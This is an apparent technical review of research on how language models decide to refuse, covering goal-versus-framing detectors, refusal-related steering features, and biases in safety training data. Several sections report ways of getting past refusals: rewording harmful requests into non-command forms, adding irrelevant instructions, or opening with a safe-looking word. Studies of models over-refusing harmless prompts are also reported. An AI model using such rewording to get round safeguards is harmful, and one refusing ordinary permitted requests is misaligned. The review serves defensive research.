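Vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. For example, if a number g identifies the goal, the vectors (g, 0) and (0, g) are always at right angles, yet g can be read from either one. Farzam and colleagues don't aim to separate goal and framing completely, because some goals and framings don't make sense together and because they think a detector may need signals about how the two combine.

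To measure the separation they used η², the share of the variation in a vector that differences between categories account for. It runs from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B they report:

| | Goal vector | Framing vector |
|---|---|---|
| Variation associated with the goal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Variation associated with the framing | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The goal vector is mostly associated with the goal, but the framing vector is associated with the goal nearly as strongly as with the framing. The main text and the appendix give different figures for Mistral-7B. In the appendix, the model's framing vector is associated slightly more with the goal (0.26) than with the framing (0.25).

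Without a chance baseline, it is hard to tell how much of this is leakage. Sorting N random numbers into k groups gives an average η² of (k − 1)/(N − 1), which can be substantial when there are many small groups. The team added 983 bare requests, one per goal. If those are all the goals and the calculation covers all 6,269 prompts, random vectors would average about 0.16. Much of the 0.18 could then be chance, and so could much of the 0.22 offered as evidence that the framing vector works. Recomputing η² after shuffling the labels would give the right baseline.

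Farzam and colleagues built their detector, FrameShield, on the framing vectors. It learns the main ways these vectors vary across about 1,200 harmless prompts, then scores a new prompt by how much of its framing vector falls outside that pattern. It flags the prompt as suspicious if this score exceeds the 95th percentile. One version uses the language model's last layer, and another uses whichever layer best separates 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones.

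The tests of FrameShield covered eight language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states, classified 59% to 75% of the prompts correctly. FrameShield scored 58% to 82% using the last layer and 74% to 94% using the selected layer. The selected-layer version beat JBShield on every model, with the largest gain on Qwen2.5-7B, from 66% to 94%.

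On categories of goals left out of FrameShield's reference set, the accuracy of its selected-layer version fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B. Accuracy rose on three other models, and the average over all eight went from 81% to 74%. A detector that ignores goals should work just as well on new ones, and Farzam and colleagues present this as a strength of FrameShield. The drops suggest that the framing vectors still depend on the goal, unless the new categories also came with different framings.

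FrameShield needs the framing vector to depend partly on the goal. If the vector carried no trace of the goal, it would be identical for a novelist who wants a scene about getting home safely and one who uses the same set-up to obtain dangerous instructions, and no detector could distinguish the two from that vector alone. High accuracy is therefore useful to a developer, but it is poor evidence that the language model keeps goal and framing apart. Even a clean split would show only that ReDAct can recover the information.

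### Instructions that have nothing to do with the harm

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request can make models of various types and sizes less likely to refuse. The harmful goal stays the same, so refusal in those cases depends on something besides harm.

The study used differences in means to find subspaces (all the combinations of a few chosen directions) related to refusal, harm and instructions in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Across the model's layers, some of the information about harm and instructions was shared between these subspaces and some was separate. This seems to fall between joint refusal and a mixed signal, in which the model has partly distinct signals for harm and instructions but neither is clean.

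Steering results also support this. A vector computed from prompts without the neutral instructions did not restore refusal once those instructions were present, but vectors related to instructions but not to refusal did. A harm or refusal direction estimated from plain requests may therefore work less well when a user surrounds the request with other material.

Still, adding an instruction differs from changing the grammatical mood of one, because it makes the prompt longer and gives the model something harmless to do, which may compete with refusing. Choosing an answer letter seemed to compete with refusal similarly in Llama. Researchers could control for this by adding the same neutral material as a statement or a question and checking whether refusal falls by as much.

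### What a sound factorial test would need

A factorial experiment includes every combination of the things it varies, so that researchers can work out the effect of each one and whether they interact. With two forms and two kinds of content, there are four average hidden states to compare. If H and S stand for harmful and safe, and C and Q for command and question, then:

harm effect = ½ [(HC − SC) + (HQ − SQ)]

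form effect = ½ [(HC − HQ) + (SC − SQ)]

interaction = (HC − SC) − (HQ − SQ)

In the toy table, these are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A nonzero interaction would mean that harm changes the hidden state differently in commands than in questions.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the behaviour of AI agents. It divides a harmful request into a topic, an operation and a phrase that makes the request more specific, then neutralises or removes these parts in every combination, giving eight versions of each request. The effect of the operation is the average difference it makes across the four combinations of the other two parts. Only 147 of the 296 requests contained all three parts. The edits are meant to change what the user is asking for, so the paper tests content, but the method would also work for form.

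Writers could produce much of the material automatically. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) separates the phrase that tells the assistant what to produce, such as "Write a script", from the harmful content that follows. A rule-based program found both parts in 361 of 370 requests. Replacing only the opening phrase would leave the harmful wording unchanged.

The harmful and harmless prompts should also share their vocabulary. Swapping a dangerous object for a safe one keeps the grammar the same, but a probe can then succeed by recognising the object. A stricter control rearranges the same words, for example by swapping "neighbour" and "stalker" in a request for protection. Loosely matched prompts can inflate probe scores more in some languages than in others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) replaced unrelated harmless prompts with ones that resembled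 the harmful prompts on the surface. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC of harm probes fell by 0.003 in English but by 0.276 in languages with little training text.

Mood, force, and use or mention need separate comparisons, and the translation requests in the section on speech acts show how to vary each one. For example, the command "Write a guide to making candles" is better matched with "I would like a guide to making candles" than with "Candles are easy to make at home". The last sentence doesn't ask for anything, so it differs from the command in force and task as well as mood.

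How researchers compute a direction matters as much as the prompts they use. A direction computed from the difference between replies such as "I can't" and "Of course" may capture the style of those phrases without representing harm in the request. A better method would compute the direction from requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, with form and harm balanced between the two groups.

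Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which data vary most, can miss the harm direction. Suppose a researcher uses only commands and subtracts the hidden state of each harmless prompt from that of its harmful partner. In the toy model, two such differences might be (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the second numbers are incidental variation between the pairs. Their average is (2, 0), the harm direction. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes the harm signal and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The main direction is then (0, 1), the toy model's direction for command form, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that form matters more than content. Using the plain average, or running the analysis without subtracting it, avoids this error.

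The test set should cover whole topics that were left out of training, not just new prompts. A probe trained on some requests about fraud may recognise others by their vocabulary. If a probe trained without any fraud examples still separates harmful from harmless requests about fraud, in both commands and questions, it is more likely to be detecting a general harm signal.

Even a perfect probe result would not show whether refusal depends on the signals the probe found. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used an intervention that could help answer this. The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3 7B, an open model. It swapped part of the hidden state between the two requests in each pair, then measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. The swapped part came from a subspace for moral content, built from the differences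 between moral and neutral texts.

The more of the moral subspace was swapped, the more OLMo's moral judgements changed. The effect on refusal levelled off at about the effect of a single harm direction, and about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content than it did in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson registered the plan in advance and compared the measurements with what chance would produce.

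The same kind of swap could test the effect of form. Researchers would take the part of a harmful command's hidden state that distinguishes commands from questions and put it into the hidden state of the matching harmful question, leaving the harm signal unchanged. If the model became more likely to refuse while its harm score stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for joint refusal. If the harm score rose too, either the supposed command signal would contain some information about harm, or later layers would be combining form and harm.

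## What happens when the signal for commands is turned up or down

In tests by Klerings and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B refused every harmful command. But it answered up to 24 of the same 100 requests when they were put in another grammatical form, even though a harm probe worked about equally well on all the forms. The team then looked for a feature in the model that responds to grammar and feeds into refusal. They found a candidate and turned it up in requests that Gemma had answered and down in commands that it had refused.

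### Working back from refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) devised the search method in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They wanted to know how Gemma-2 2B works out, from a prompt, how far to move along its refusal direction. They measured that movement with a refusal score:

R = r · h

Here h is the layer-15 hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and r is the refusal direction. The higher R is, the more likely the model is to refuse.

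Next they computed the gradient of R at layer 5. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in the earlier hidden state, giving the rate at which R changes as that number changes. Multiplying it by a sparse autoencoder feature gives that feature's score:

score = d · ∇R

where d is the feature's direction. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.5, 2). A feature with direction (1, 0) scores 0.5, while one with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, so a small push along the latter raises R almost four times as much. This lets researchers rank thousands of features without steering with each one.

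The team tried the method on three harmless prompts that they wrote to be near the border between answering and refusing. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the highest-scoring features had labels related to erotic content, sexual violence and domination, and features for greetings and farewells had some of the most negative scores. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, the top features included one for fraud. Adding that feature at its maximum activation made Gemma refuse to explain how to scam people, although the prompt contained no such request.

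One reader of the post objected that models tend to come up with a reason for refusing after the fact, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. The team agreed that this often happens, but pointed out that the reasons in their examples matched the features they had added. They also called the three prompts "very cherry-picked" and said the method gives less readable results for prompts far from the border.

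All these features concern content. Two of the three prompts are questions, so pushing the model towards a harmful reading was enough to make it refuse even without a command.

### A search restricted to grammar

Klerings and colleagues adapted the method to look for grammatical features. They computed the gradients on harmful prompts that Gemma had answered, all written in the form that most weakened its refusals. Prompts that Gemma already refuses are less useful because their gradient is close to zero, since a further push hardly changes R. They averaged each feature's score over the answered prompts and repeated the search in layers 1 to 5, because early layers usually carry grammatical information.

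To filter for grammar, they then used a separate collection of sentences to compare each feature's average activation on commands with its average on the form that had weakened refusals. Of the features that were more active on commands, they kept the 50 with the highest scores in each layer. Finally, they read the features' labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues them, and chose by hand those that seemed related to grammar or phrasing.

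To set the steering strength, the researchers tried multiples of each feature's maximum activation, from −5 to 5, and measured the effect on R. Very strong positive steering lowered R again, probably because it corrupted the hidden states or changed the topic. Nine features remained after this step. Most of the published results concern one in layer 5, labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

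### The effect on refusals

Gemma had answered 97 harmful prompts across the seven other forms. These came from only 100 base requests, so some are the same request in different wordings. With the command feature turned up, Gemma refused all 97. It also refused 49% to 66% of the harmless prompts it had answered before, depending on the form.

Steering with three randomly chosen features caused refusals on 18% of the harmful prompts that had previously been answered. Almost any disturbance can therefore cause refusals on some of these prompts, but the command feature had a much larger effect.

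Turning the feature down had a smaller effect. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands before, and it now gave some kind of answer to 23 of them. Only eight of those answers were harmful. Some of the others avoided the request without openly refusing it. When asked for a blog post in favour of an atrocity, Gemma wrote about how much the world would lose. The steering may have removed the refusal while Gemma still avoided the harm, or it may have changed how Gemma interpreted the request.

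The same steering led Gemma to answer nine of the 25 harmless commands it had refused (36%). Steering with a layer 1 feature, labeled as relating to infinitive verbs that indicate actions or instructions, raised this to 76%.

Klerings and colleagues repeated the search on two larger models and found features with similar effects:

| | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the feature | Imperative verbs and commands | Instructions | Getting guidance or instructions |
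| Turned up: answered harmful prompts now refused | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Turned up: answered harmless prompts now refused | 55% | 58% | 44% |
| Turned down: refused harmful commands now answered harmfully | 8% | 23% | 3% |
| Turned down: refused harmless commands now answered | 36% | 20% | 0% |

Turning the feature up has a similar effect in all three models, but the effect of turning it down varies a good deal and is nearly absent in Llama. The labels for Qwen and Llama refer to instructions rather than the imperative mood, which matters for interpreting what the features represent.

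### A soft AND or a plain sum

Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on command form and harm together. Gemma does not strictly require both, since it refused most of the harmful prompts in every form. At most, each signal strengthens the effect of the other. This would explain why turning up the command feature affected every harmful prompt but only about half of the harmless ones, and why everyday commands caused almost no refusals in the larger models they tested.

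However, the model could produce the same pattern by adding the two signals and refusing when the total is high enough. Suppose each request has a harm score, command form adds 2 to it, and the model refuses at a total of 10 or more. Suppose also that five harmful requests score 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17, and five harmless requests that look somewhat alarming score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8.

If users phrase all ten requests as questions, the model refuses four of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. If they phrase them as commands, it refuses all five harmful requests and the harmless one that scores 8 + 2 = 10. Turning the command signal up by 5 in the questions raises the harmful question that the model had answered from 9 to 14, so the model refuses it. It also refuses three of the five harmless questions, which now score 10 or more. Turning the signal down by 3 in the commands lowers the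 weakest harmful command from 11 to 8, so the model answers it. The model still refuses the other four harmful commands, which remain at 10 or above.

| | Toy sum | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands refused | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful prompts refused in other forms | 80% | 76% to 98% |
| Alarming but harmless commands refused | 20% | 25% |
| Alarming but harmless prompts refused in other forms | 0% | 8% to 30% |
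| Signal turned up: answered harmful prompts now refused | 100% | 100% |
| Signal turned up: answered harmless prompts now refused | 60% | 49% to 66% |
| Signal turned down: harmful commands no longer refused | 20% | 23% |

The match shows that the steering results don't require an AND. It isn't evidence that Gemma uses a sum, because the toy scores were picked to fit. The same push has a larger effect on the harmful prompts because they start closer to the threshold. An everyday request with a harm score of 0 would reach only 2 as a command, so the model would never refuse it.

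To see what would distinguish a soft AND from a sum, suppose that command form multiplies the harm score by 1.25 instead of adding 2:

| Request | Total as a question | Total as a command, by addition | Total as a command, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Alarming but harmless | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Everyday | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 10, the model refuses only the harmful command under either rule, so the rules can be distinguished by their totals but not by refusal counts. Under addition, command form raises every total by the same amount, while under multiplication it raises the total more for more harmful requests and not at all for everyday ones.

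In a real model, researchers could use R as the total and calculate the interaction in the factorial test by subtracting the effect of harm in questions from its effect in commands. With everyday requests as the safe ones, addition gives (10 − 2) − (8 − 0) = 0, and multiplication gives (10 − 0) − (8 − 0) = 2. A clearly positive interaction would support a soft AND. Researchers could also add the same small amount of the command feature to harmful, alarming and everyday questions and compare how much R rises. Klerings and colleagues report steering results for the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that resemble them, but not for everyday prompts.

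Everyday questions are especially useful here because they start with neither the command signal nor the harm signal. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AND gates, which need both inputs to have any effect, from "ADDER" gates, which sum their inputs. Removing one input while both are present can reveal either kind of gate. Adding one input while both are absent reveals an ADDER but not a complete AND. Lowering the command feature in a harmful command is therefore less informative about the type of gate than raising it in an everyday question.

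### Evidence on how the signals combine

The published refusal counts show little sign of an interaction between command form and harm. Gemma refused 100% of harmful commands and 25% of harmless ones. Those rates are 16 and 12 points higher than its averages for the six other forms, 84% and 13%, which leave out statements because Gemma refused them about as often as commands. But the rate for harmful prompts couldn't rise above 100%, and the harmless prompts resemble harmful requests closely enough that they may carry some of the harm signal, so a soft AND could produce similar numbers.

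A strong harm signal can also cause refusals without a command. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, Khindkar and Povarova set 250 features associated with harmful prompts to their average values on such prompts while the model processed 50 harmless questions. The model refused eight of them, in one case calling learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Random features of matching strength caused no refusals in 150 trials. This is further evidence against a strict AND, but it fits both a sum and a soft AND, since both allow a strong harm signal to cause refusal by itself.

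Studies of other behaviours suggest that adding up the effects of separate features is a reasonable starting assumption. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, switched combinations of 16 features on and off in three models and measured the effect on tasks such as copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects. A prediction that only added up the separate effects ranked new combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the true order. Including interactions between pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

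Interactions mattered more when a model was steered on exam questions, where including pairwise interactions raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. The refusal experiments also use steering, so addition could fit unaltered prompts well but not steered ones.

R has limits as a measure of refusal too. Klerings and colleagues chose the downward strength to bring R for the harmful commands below the average for prompts that Gemma answered, but Gemma still refused 77 of the 100 commands. Something other than R at layer 15 must have sustained those refusals, perhaps one of the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. A test for an interaction should therefore also use a second measure, such as Weng and colleagues' balance between refusal words and compliance words at the start of the reply. Researchers should choose the scale beforehand, because taking logarithms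 turns a product into a sum.

Whichever rule Gemma follows, the steering experiment doesn't show that it keeps the command and harm signals separate before combining them. Turning up the command feature might also make Gemma represent a request as more harmful, as turning up the fraud feature apparently did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. That would suggest a mixed signal rather than joint refusal. Klerings and colleagues could check this by running their harm probe on later layers of the steered model, or by using the reply-inversion test.

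### Whether the feature represents grammar

A feature that responds to commands for reasons unrelated to grammar could have passed the filter. Klerings and colleagues took the commands from a collection of sitcom dialogue and Wikipedia deletion debates, and the comparison sentences from a different, more general collection, so differences in topic and style could affect the averages. Any positive difference between the averages was enough for a feature to pass. A better filter would use the same sentences in both forms.

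Language models wrote the labels that guided the final choice, and Klerings and colleagues treat them only as rough descriptions. The other eight features raise some doubt about the role of mood. Turning up a feature labeled as phrases beginning with "how to" made Gemma refuse 96% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and turning up one labeled as requests for information and suggestions made it refuse 78%. Neither label describes the imperative mood. Together with the labels in Qwen and Llama, they suggest a signal for wanting instructions, which a user can express in any mood. In speech-act terms, that signal would be closer to the force of a request, or to the kind of help requested, than to the request's grammar.

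Labels can also fail to predict what steering does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma-2 2B feature that seemed to represent statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". When they turned it down far enough, Gemma began to speak as "we", as though it belonged to a group. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives a possible reason. Features that respond to a concept in the input are often poor at steering a model towards it. The features that steer well have a strong effect on the output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes only its response to input.

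### Better controls

Klerings and colleagues selected features that were likely to raise R, then confirmed that they did before testing them on refusals. The random features were not selected this way, so they are a weak control. A stronger control would use features that score equally high in the gradient search but are unrelated to grammar, such as those for fraud or infectious disease, and adjust the steering so that each raises R by the same amount. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes other features that affect refusal, so there should be plenty of candidates.

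If such features also made Gemma refuse all 97 prompts, the perfect score would mostly reflect the selection method. The command feature could still help explain the gap between commands and questions, but the evidence would have to come from how its natural activation differs between the two.

The harmful prompts used to find the features were also among those used to test them. The feature did work on prompts in the other forms, but those were rewordings of the same 100 requests. Finding the features with some of the requests and testing them on the rest would show whether the effect extends to new requests.

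The team gave the random features the same coefficients as the command feature, but if those coefficients multiplied each feature's own maximum activation, a random feature with a lower maximum received a weaker push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that even when pushes were matched in size, random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so they compared the type of damage each direction caused instead of treating the random directions as a neutral baseline.

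### Steering beyond natural values

Klerings and colleagues turned the command feature up by adding 1.5 times its maximum activation at every token of the prompt, and turned it down by subtracting 2.5 times the maximum. Neither change resembles what happens when a user changes a question into a command. In ordinary text, a sparse feature is active on only a few tokens and seldom near its maximum, and the subtraction pushes the hidden state well past the point where the feature is absent.

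How a feature is steered can matter a great deal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examines a feature that responds to names the same Gemma-2 2B chat model doesn't recognise. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting the feature near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token, raised the share by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it far beyond that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

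The problem doesn't affect every direction. Che and Li also computed a refusal direction. When they set the activation along it, at a single token, to its average value for refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points. A natural change to the command feature might therefore also affect refusal, but experiments with strong steering can't show that it does.

Che and Li test this by exchanging values between matched prompts. Installation copies a feature's value from a prompt that produces a behaviour into one that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. The swap suggested earlier, from a harmful command to the matching question, is an installation. Using the command feature for it would let researchers calculate how much of the gap the feature accounts for:

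share = (refusals after installation − refusals of questions) / (refusals of commands − refusals of questions)

If Gemma refused 76 of 100 harmful questions and all 100 matching commands, and installing the command signal in the questions raised their refusals to 88, it would close 12/24, or half, of the gap. Questions and commands have different words in different places, so researchers would have to decide beforehand which tokens to match. The last token of the prompt template is the same in both, but much of the command signal may lie on the verb.

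Installing a signal and removing it can change a model's behaviour by very different amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, installing a direction that represents whether a name is familiar to the model reproduced 89% of the behavioural gap, while removing it eliminated only 7%. For a comparable direction in Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the model may compensate when researchers remove a signal from one place.

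Turning the command feature down had only a weak effect. Klerings and colleagues take this as a sign that harm can sustain refusal without the command signal. But the eight other features they found may carry much of the same information, so lowering one could leave most of the command signal in place. They also chose the upward strength that had the largest effect on R, but the weakest downward strength that crossed their boundary. This would make the two results unequal even if the feature worked equally well in both directions.

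Lowering all nine features together would test the first of these explanations, but the model might stop working properly. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features at once in Qwen3-1.7B, its recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into sentences filled with placeholders. Suppressing any one of the three at the same strength had left the recipes and instructions intact. Standard checks for repetition and length can miss this kind of damage, so researchers would need to read the replies before counting those without a refusal as answers.

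## The grammar of training data, and what refusal training can do about it

If strengthening a signal for commands makes a model refuse, the model probably learned to associate commands with refusals. It most likely learned this during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The example replies to harmful requests are usually refusals, so anything else those requests have in common can become a cue for refusing.

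*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies such cues by deleting only the openly harmful words from harmful training examples. A model can learn to treat the harmless wording that remains as a reason to refuse. Harmless prompts that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the remaining wording than harmless prompts that it answered did. If most harmful examples are commands, command form could be one of these cues.

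### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues counted commands and questions in three post-training collections that their developers have published. They looked at the last sentence of each English prompt, and the table gives the share that were commands:

| Collection | Imitating example replies | Next stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | (two stages only) |
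| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Active sentences were more dominant still, at 96% to 97%.

These counts are rough. A prompt that asks a long question and ends with "Answer in one word" counts as a command, and neither category fits statements or fragments. The sorting program was almost perfect on 200 prompts from the team's own benchmark, but those are tidy single sentences, unlike much of the training data.

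In the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 training data, the safety portion is more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest, but models trained on this data still refuse less reliably when the wording changes. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the safety portion could not offset the strong bias towards commands in the rest of the data.

That explanation has a problem, because nearly all the remaining data consists of requests that the model should answer. Suppose a collection has 1,000 safety examples, all refused and half of them commands, and 9,000 ordinary examples, all answered and three-quarters of them commands:

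| | Refused | Answered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 500 | 6,750 | 7% |
| Questions | 500 | 2,250 | 18% |

A model that learned only this pattern would refuse questions more readily than commands, but Klerings and colleagues observed the opposite. So the surplus of ordinary commands can't by itself explain why models refuse commands more readily.

The safety portion may be less balanced between commands and questions than it looks. Safety data often includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. If many of the questions are such prompts, most of the refused prompts could still be commands. The count also covers only commands and questions, so the forms that weaken refusal most could be nearly absent from the data.

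If refused and answered training prompts contain different mixes of grammatical forms, a prompt's form helps predict whether to refuse it. A developer checking for this bias should therefore count the forms separately in the two groups, because totals for the whole dataset, or even for its safety portion, can hide the imbalance.

### What people type

Training data could be full of commands simply because users issue so many. Šekrst and Karlić provide a comparison. They classified 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and another 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The directives among them took the following forms:

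| Form | 2023 (977 directives) | 2025 (984 directives) |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 333 (34.1%) | 276 (28.0%) |
| Question seeking information | 316 (32.3%) | 309 (31.4%) |
| Statement, such as "I need this song translated" | 172 (17.6%) | 195 (19.8%) |
| Request phrased as a question, such as "Can you translate this song?" | 83 (8.5%) | 51 (5.2%) |
| Fragment, such as "translate song" | 42 (4.3%) | 89 (9.0%) |
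| Pasted text with no instruction | 38 (3.9%) | 75 (7.6%) |

A few prompts contain both a question and a command, so they appear in both rows. The last four rows are indirect requests, which rose from 34.3% of directives to 41.7%. Fragments and pasted text account for most of that growth, while polite "Can you" questions became rarer.

The 28% here isn't comparable with the 59% to 87% in the training data, because Klerings and colleagues divided prompts only into commands and questions. To put the figures on the same footing, we can leave out everything else:

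share of commands = commands / (commands + questions)

This gives a command share of 51% (333/649) for 2023 and 47% (276/585) for 2025. Counting "Can you" requests as questions lowers the shares to 45% and 43%. By this measure, commands make up roughly half of what users write, less than in any stage of the three training collections.

It is also unclear whether users were switching from commands to questions, since the fall from 51% to 47% could be chance in samples of this size. The fall in commands as a share of all directives is less likely to be chance, but fragments and pasted text, rather than questions, took their place. By 2025 more than a third of directives were statements, fragments or pasted text, which the training-data count can't show.

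People may share conversations that went well or were funny, so the sample may not represent private use. ChatGPT's user base grew enormously between the two years, so the change may reflect new users rather than a change in how existing users write. More than half of the prompts came from the middle of a conversation, where "to English" can be a complete request. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends in a small preliminary sample from online communities devoted to prompting.

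The largest gap for refusal training is that these are prompts in general, and almost all of them may be harmless. People who want something harmful may phrase their requests differently from people who want a song translated.

### Three models with different safety examples

Klerings and colleagues tested the effect of training data directly by training three models that differed only in their safety examples. They started each from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training, and trained it on a 10% sample of Tulu-3, a collection of example replies. They cut the share of safety examples from 10% to 1% because models trained only by imitation tend to refuse too much.

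One model saw no safety examples, another saw them as commands, and for the third the team had a language model reword them into a variety of grammatical forms. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts each model answered at least once in ten tries:

| Form of the harmful prompt | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
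| Form that weakened refusal most | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Other five forms | 68% to 86% | 38% to 58% | 10% to 13% |

Command-only examples also reduced compliance with other wordings, by 12 to 36 points in the five forms on the last row compared with no safety examples. But they barely changed compliance in the worst form, where mixed examples cut it from 85% to 8%.

Klerings and colleagues describe this as a fall in the worst-case success rate. But an attacker who can choose any wording would now do best with the plain command, which succeeds 23% of the time against the mixed model. The worst case therefore fell from 85% to 23%, which is still a large improvement.

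Mixed examples also help most against someone who searches for a wording that works, and much less against people who ask in the two most common ways, commands and plain present-tense questions. The command-only model answered 38% of harmful requests worded as plain present-tense questions, and the mixed model answered 10%. But if half of all harmful requests were commands and half were these questions, the average share answered would fall only from 19% to 16.5%. Averaged equally over all eight forms, it falls from 41% to 12%.

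The model trained without safety examples answered 38% of harmful commands and 90% of the same requests in the worst form, a gap of 52 points. Adding safety examples written only as commands widened the gap to 85 points, so biased safety data made the problem worse but was probably not the only cause. Some of the original gap might come from refusals in Llama's pretraining text, or from rewordings that ask for something milder.

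The reworded examples left general ability intact:

| Test | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.80 | 63.70 | 62.85 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.29 | 61.84 | 62.87 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 77.82 | 77.59 | 77.98 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 58.15 | 56.86 | 59.52 |

The mixed model beat the command-only model on three of the four tests, by margins too small to mean much. Klerings and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless prompts in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the models over-refuse. A model that had become more likely to refuse any unusually worded prompt would produce the same low numbers in the first table.

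The same language model, following the same instructions, reworded both the training examples and the test prompts. The mixed model may therefore have learned to recognise how the rewording model phrases harmful requests, rather than harm in any wording. Training without one form and then testing on it would help separate these explanations, as would testing on prompts that people wrote.

### Why harmful commands got through again

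The rise from 0% to 23% on commands is the experiment's most informative result. If the mixed examples had taught the model to refuse harm regardless of wording, it should have refused harmful commands as reliably as harmful requests phrased in other ways.

Klerings and colleagues offer two reasons. Rewording the safety examples meant that fewer of them were commands, and most of the ordinary examples were still commands with helpful answers. They add that the problem might shrink with more data, since they used only a tenth of the collection.

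A rough calculation suggests that the number of examples doesn't fully explain the differences in compliance. With an even split over eight forms, every 10,000 training examples would include about 12 harmful requests in each form. That was enough to bring compliance for the worst form down to 8%, but compliance for commands was almost three times as high with about as many examples. For commands, unlike the other forms, refusal training had to counteract the effect of about 7,200 ordinary commands that the model learned to answer.

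This suggests that the cause is the mix of examples rather than their number. About 1.4% of commands in the command-only data led to a refusal, while the figure for the mixed data would be under 0.2%. The model may have learned that commands are nearly always safe to follow, and this may have outweighed weaker signs of harm.

Another possible contributor is that the mixed model may have seen fewer of the most blatant requests. The language model sometimes refused to reword a harmful example, and the team dropped the example after five failed attempts.

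Developers could keep every harmful command and add the other forms, which would restore the lost examples but raise the share of refusals in the data and risk over-refusal. Alternatively, they could reword the ordinary requests as well as the harmful ones, so that both had the same mix of forms. This would add no refusals, and a request's form would no longer indicate whether it was harmful. Comparing the two approaches would show whether the training data needs more examples of refused commands or fewer examples of harmless commands that the model answers.

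### Cues in sentence patterns and opening words

Grammatical mood is one of several surface features that a model can respond to instead of meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this problem in OLMo-2 models. They trained the models on facts about subjects such as countries, occupations and books, and gave each subject its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

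The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of facts correctly in the pattern that went with their subject, but only 51% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. When key words were replaced with their opposites and the pattern was kept, accuracy was still 90%. Replacing words at random with others of the same type cut it to 22%, so the pattern worked only when the wording made some sense.

Shaib and colleagues then tested whether such patterns affect refusal. OLMo-2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the team added a sentence in the style of a training set that contains no refusals, the rate fell to 2.5%. They attribute the drop to syntax, but their controls make that doubtful. A version with the same grammar and different words lowered refusals only to 36%, which suggests that the exact words caused most of the drop. Sentences in the style of mathematics problems raised refusals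 in eight of ten conditions.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found a clearer case in VLGuard, a dataset for refusal training of models that take images as well as text. More than 80% of its safe queries open with the same question word, and all the queries that open with "share" are unsafe.

After training on VLGuard, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly refused about 4% of safe queries. When Chen and colleagues reworded those queries to begin with "Share", it refused 92%. Changing the opening could also make the model answer unsafe queries. It answered 0.2% of them as originally written, 25% after they were reworded with a safe-looking opening, and 55% when the team allowed three attempts. Rewordings without that opening had little effect.

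The connection between data and behaviour is easy to see here because the cue is a single word, which the team could count. One bias can also cause both kinds of error, since a model that relies on the opening word is too strict with some harmless users and too lenient with some harmful ones. A developer who adjusts the model's overall caution will fix one error but make the other worse.

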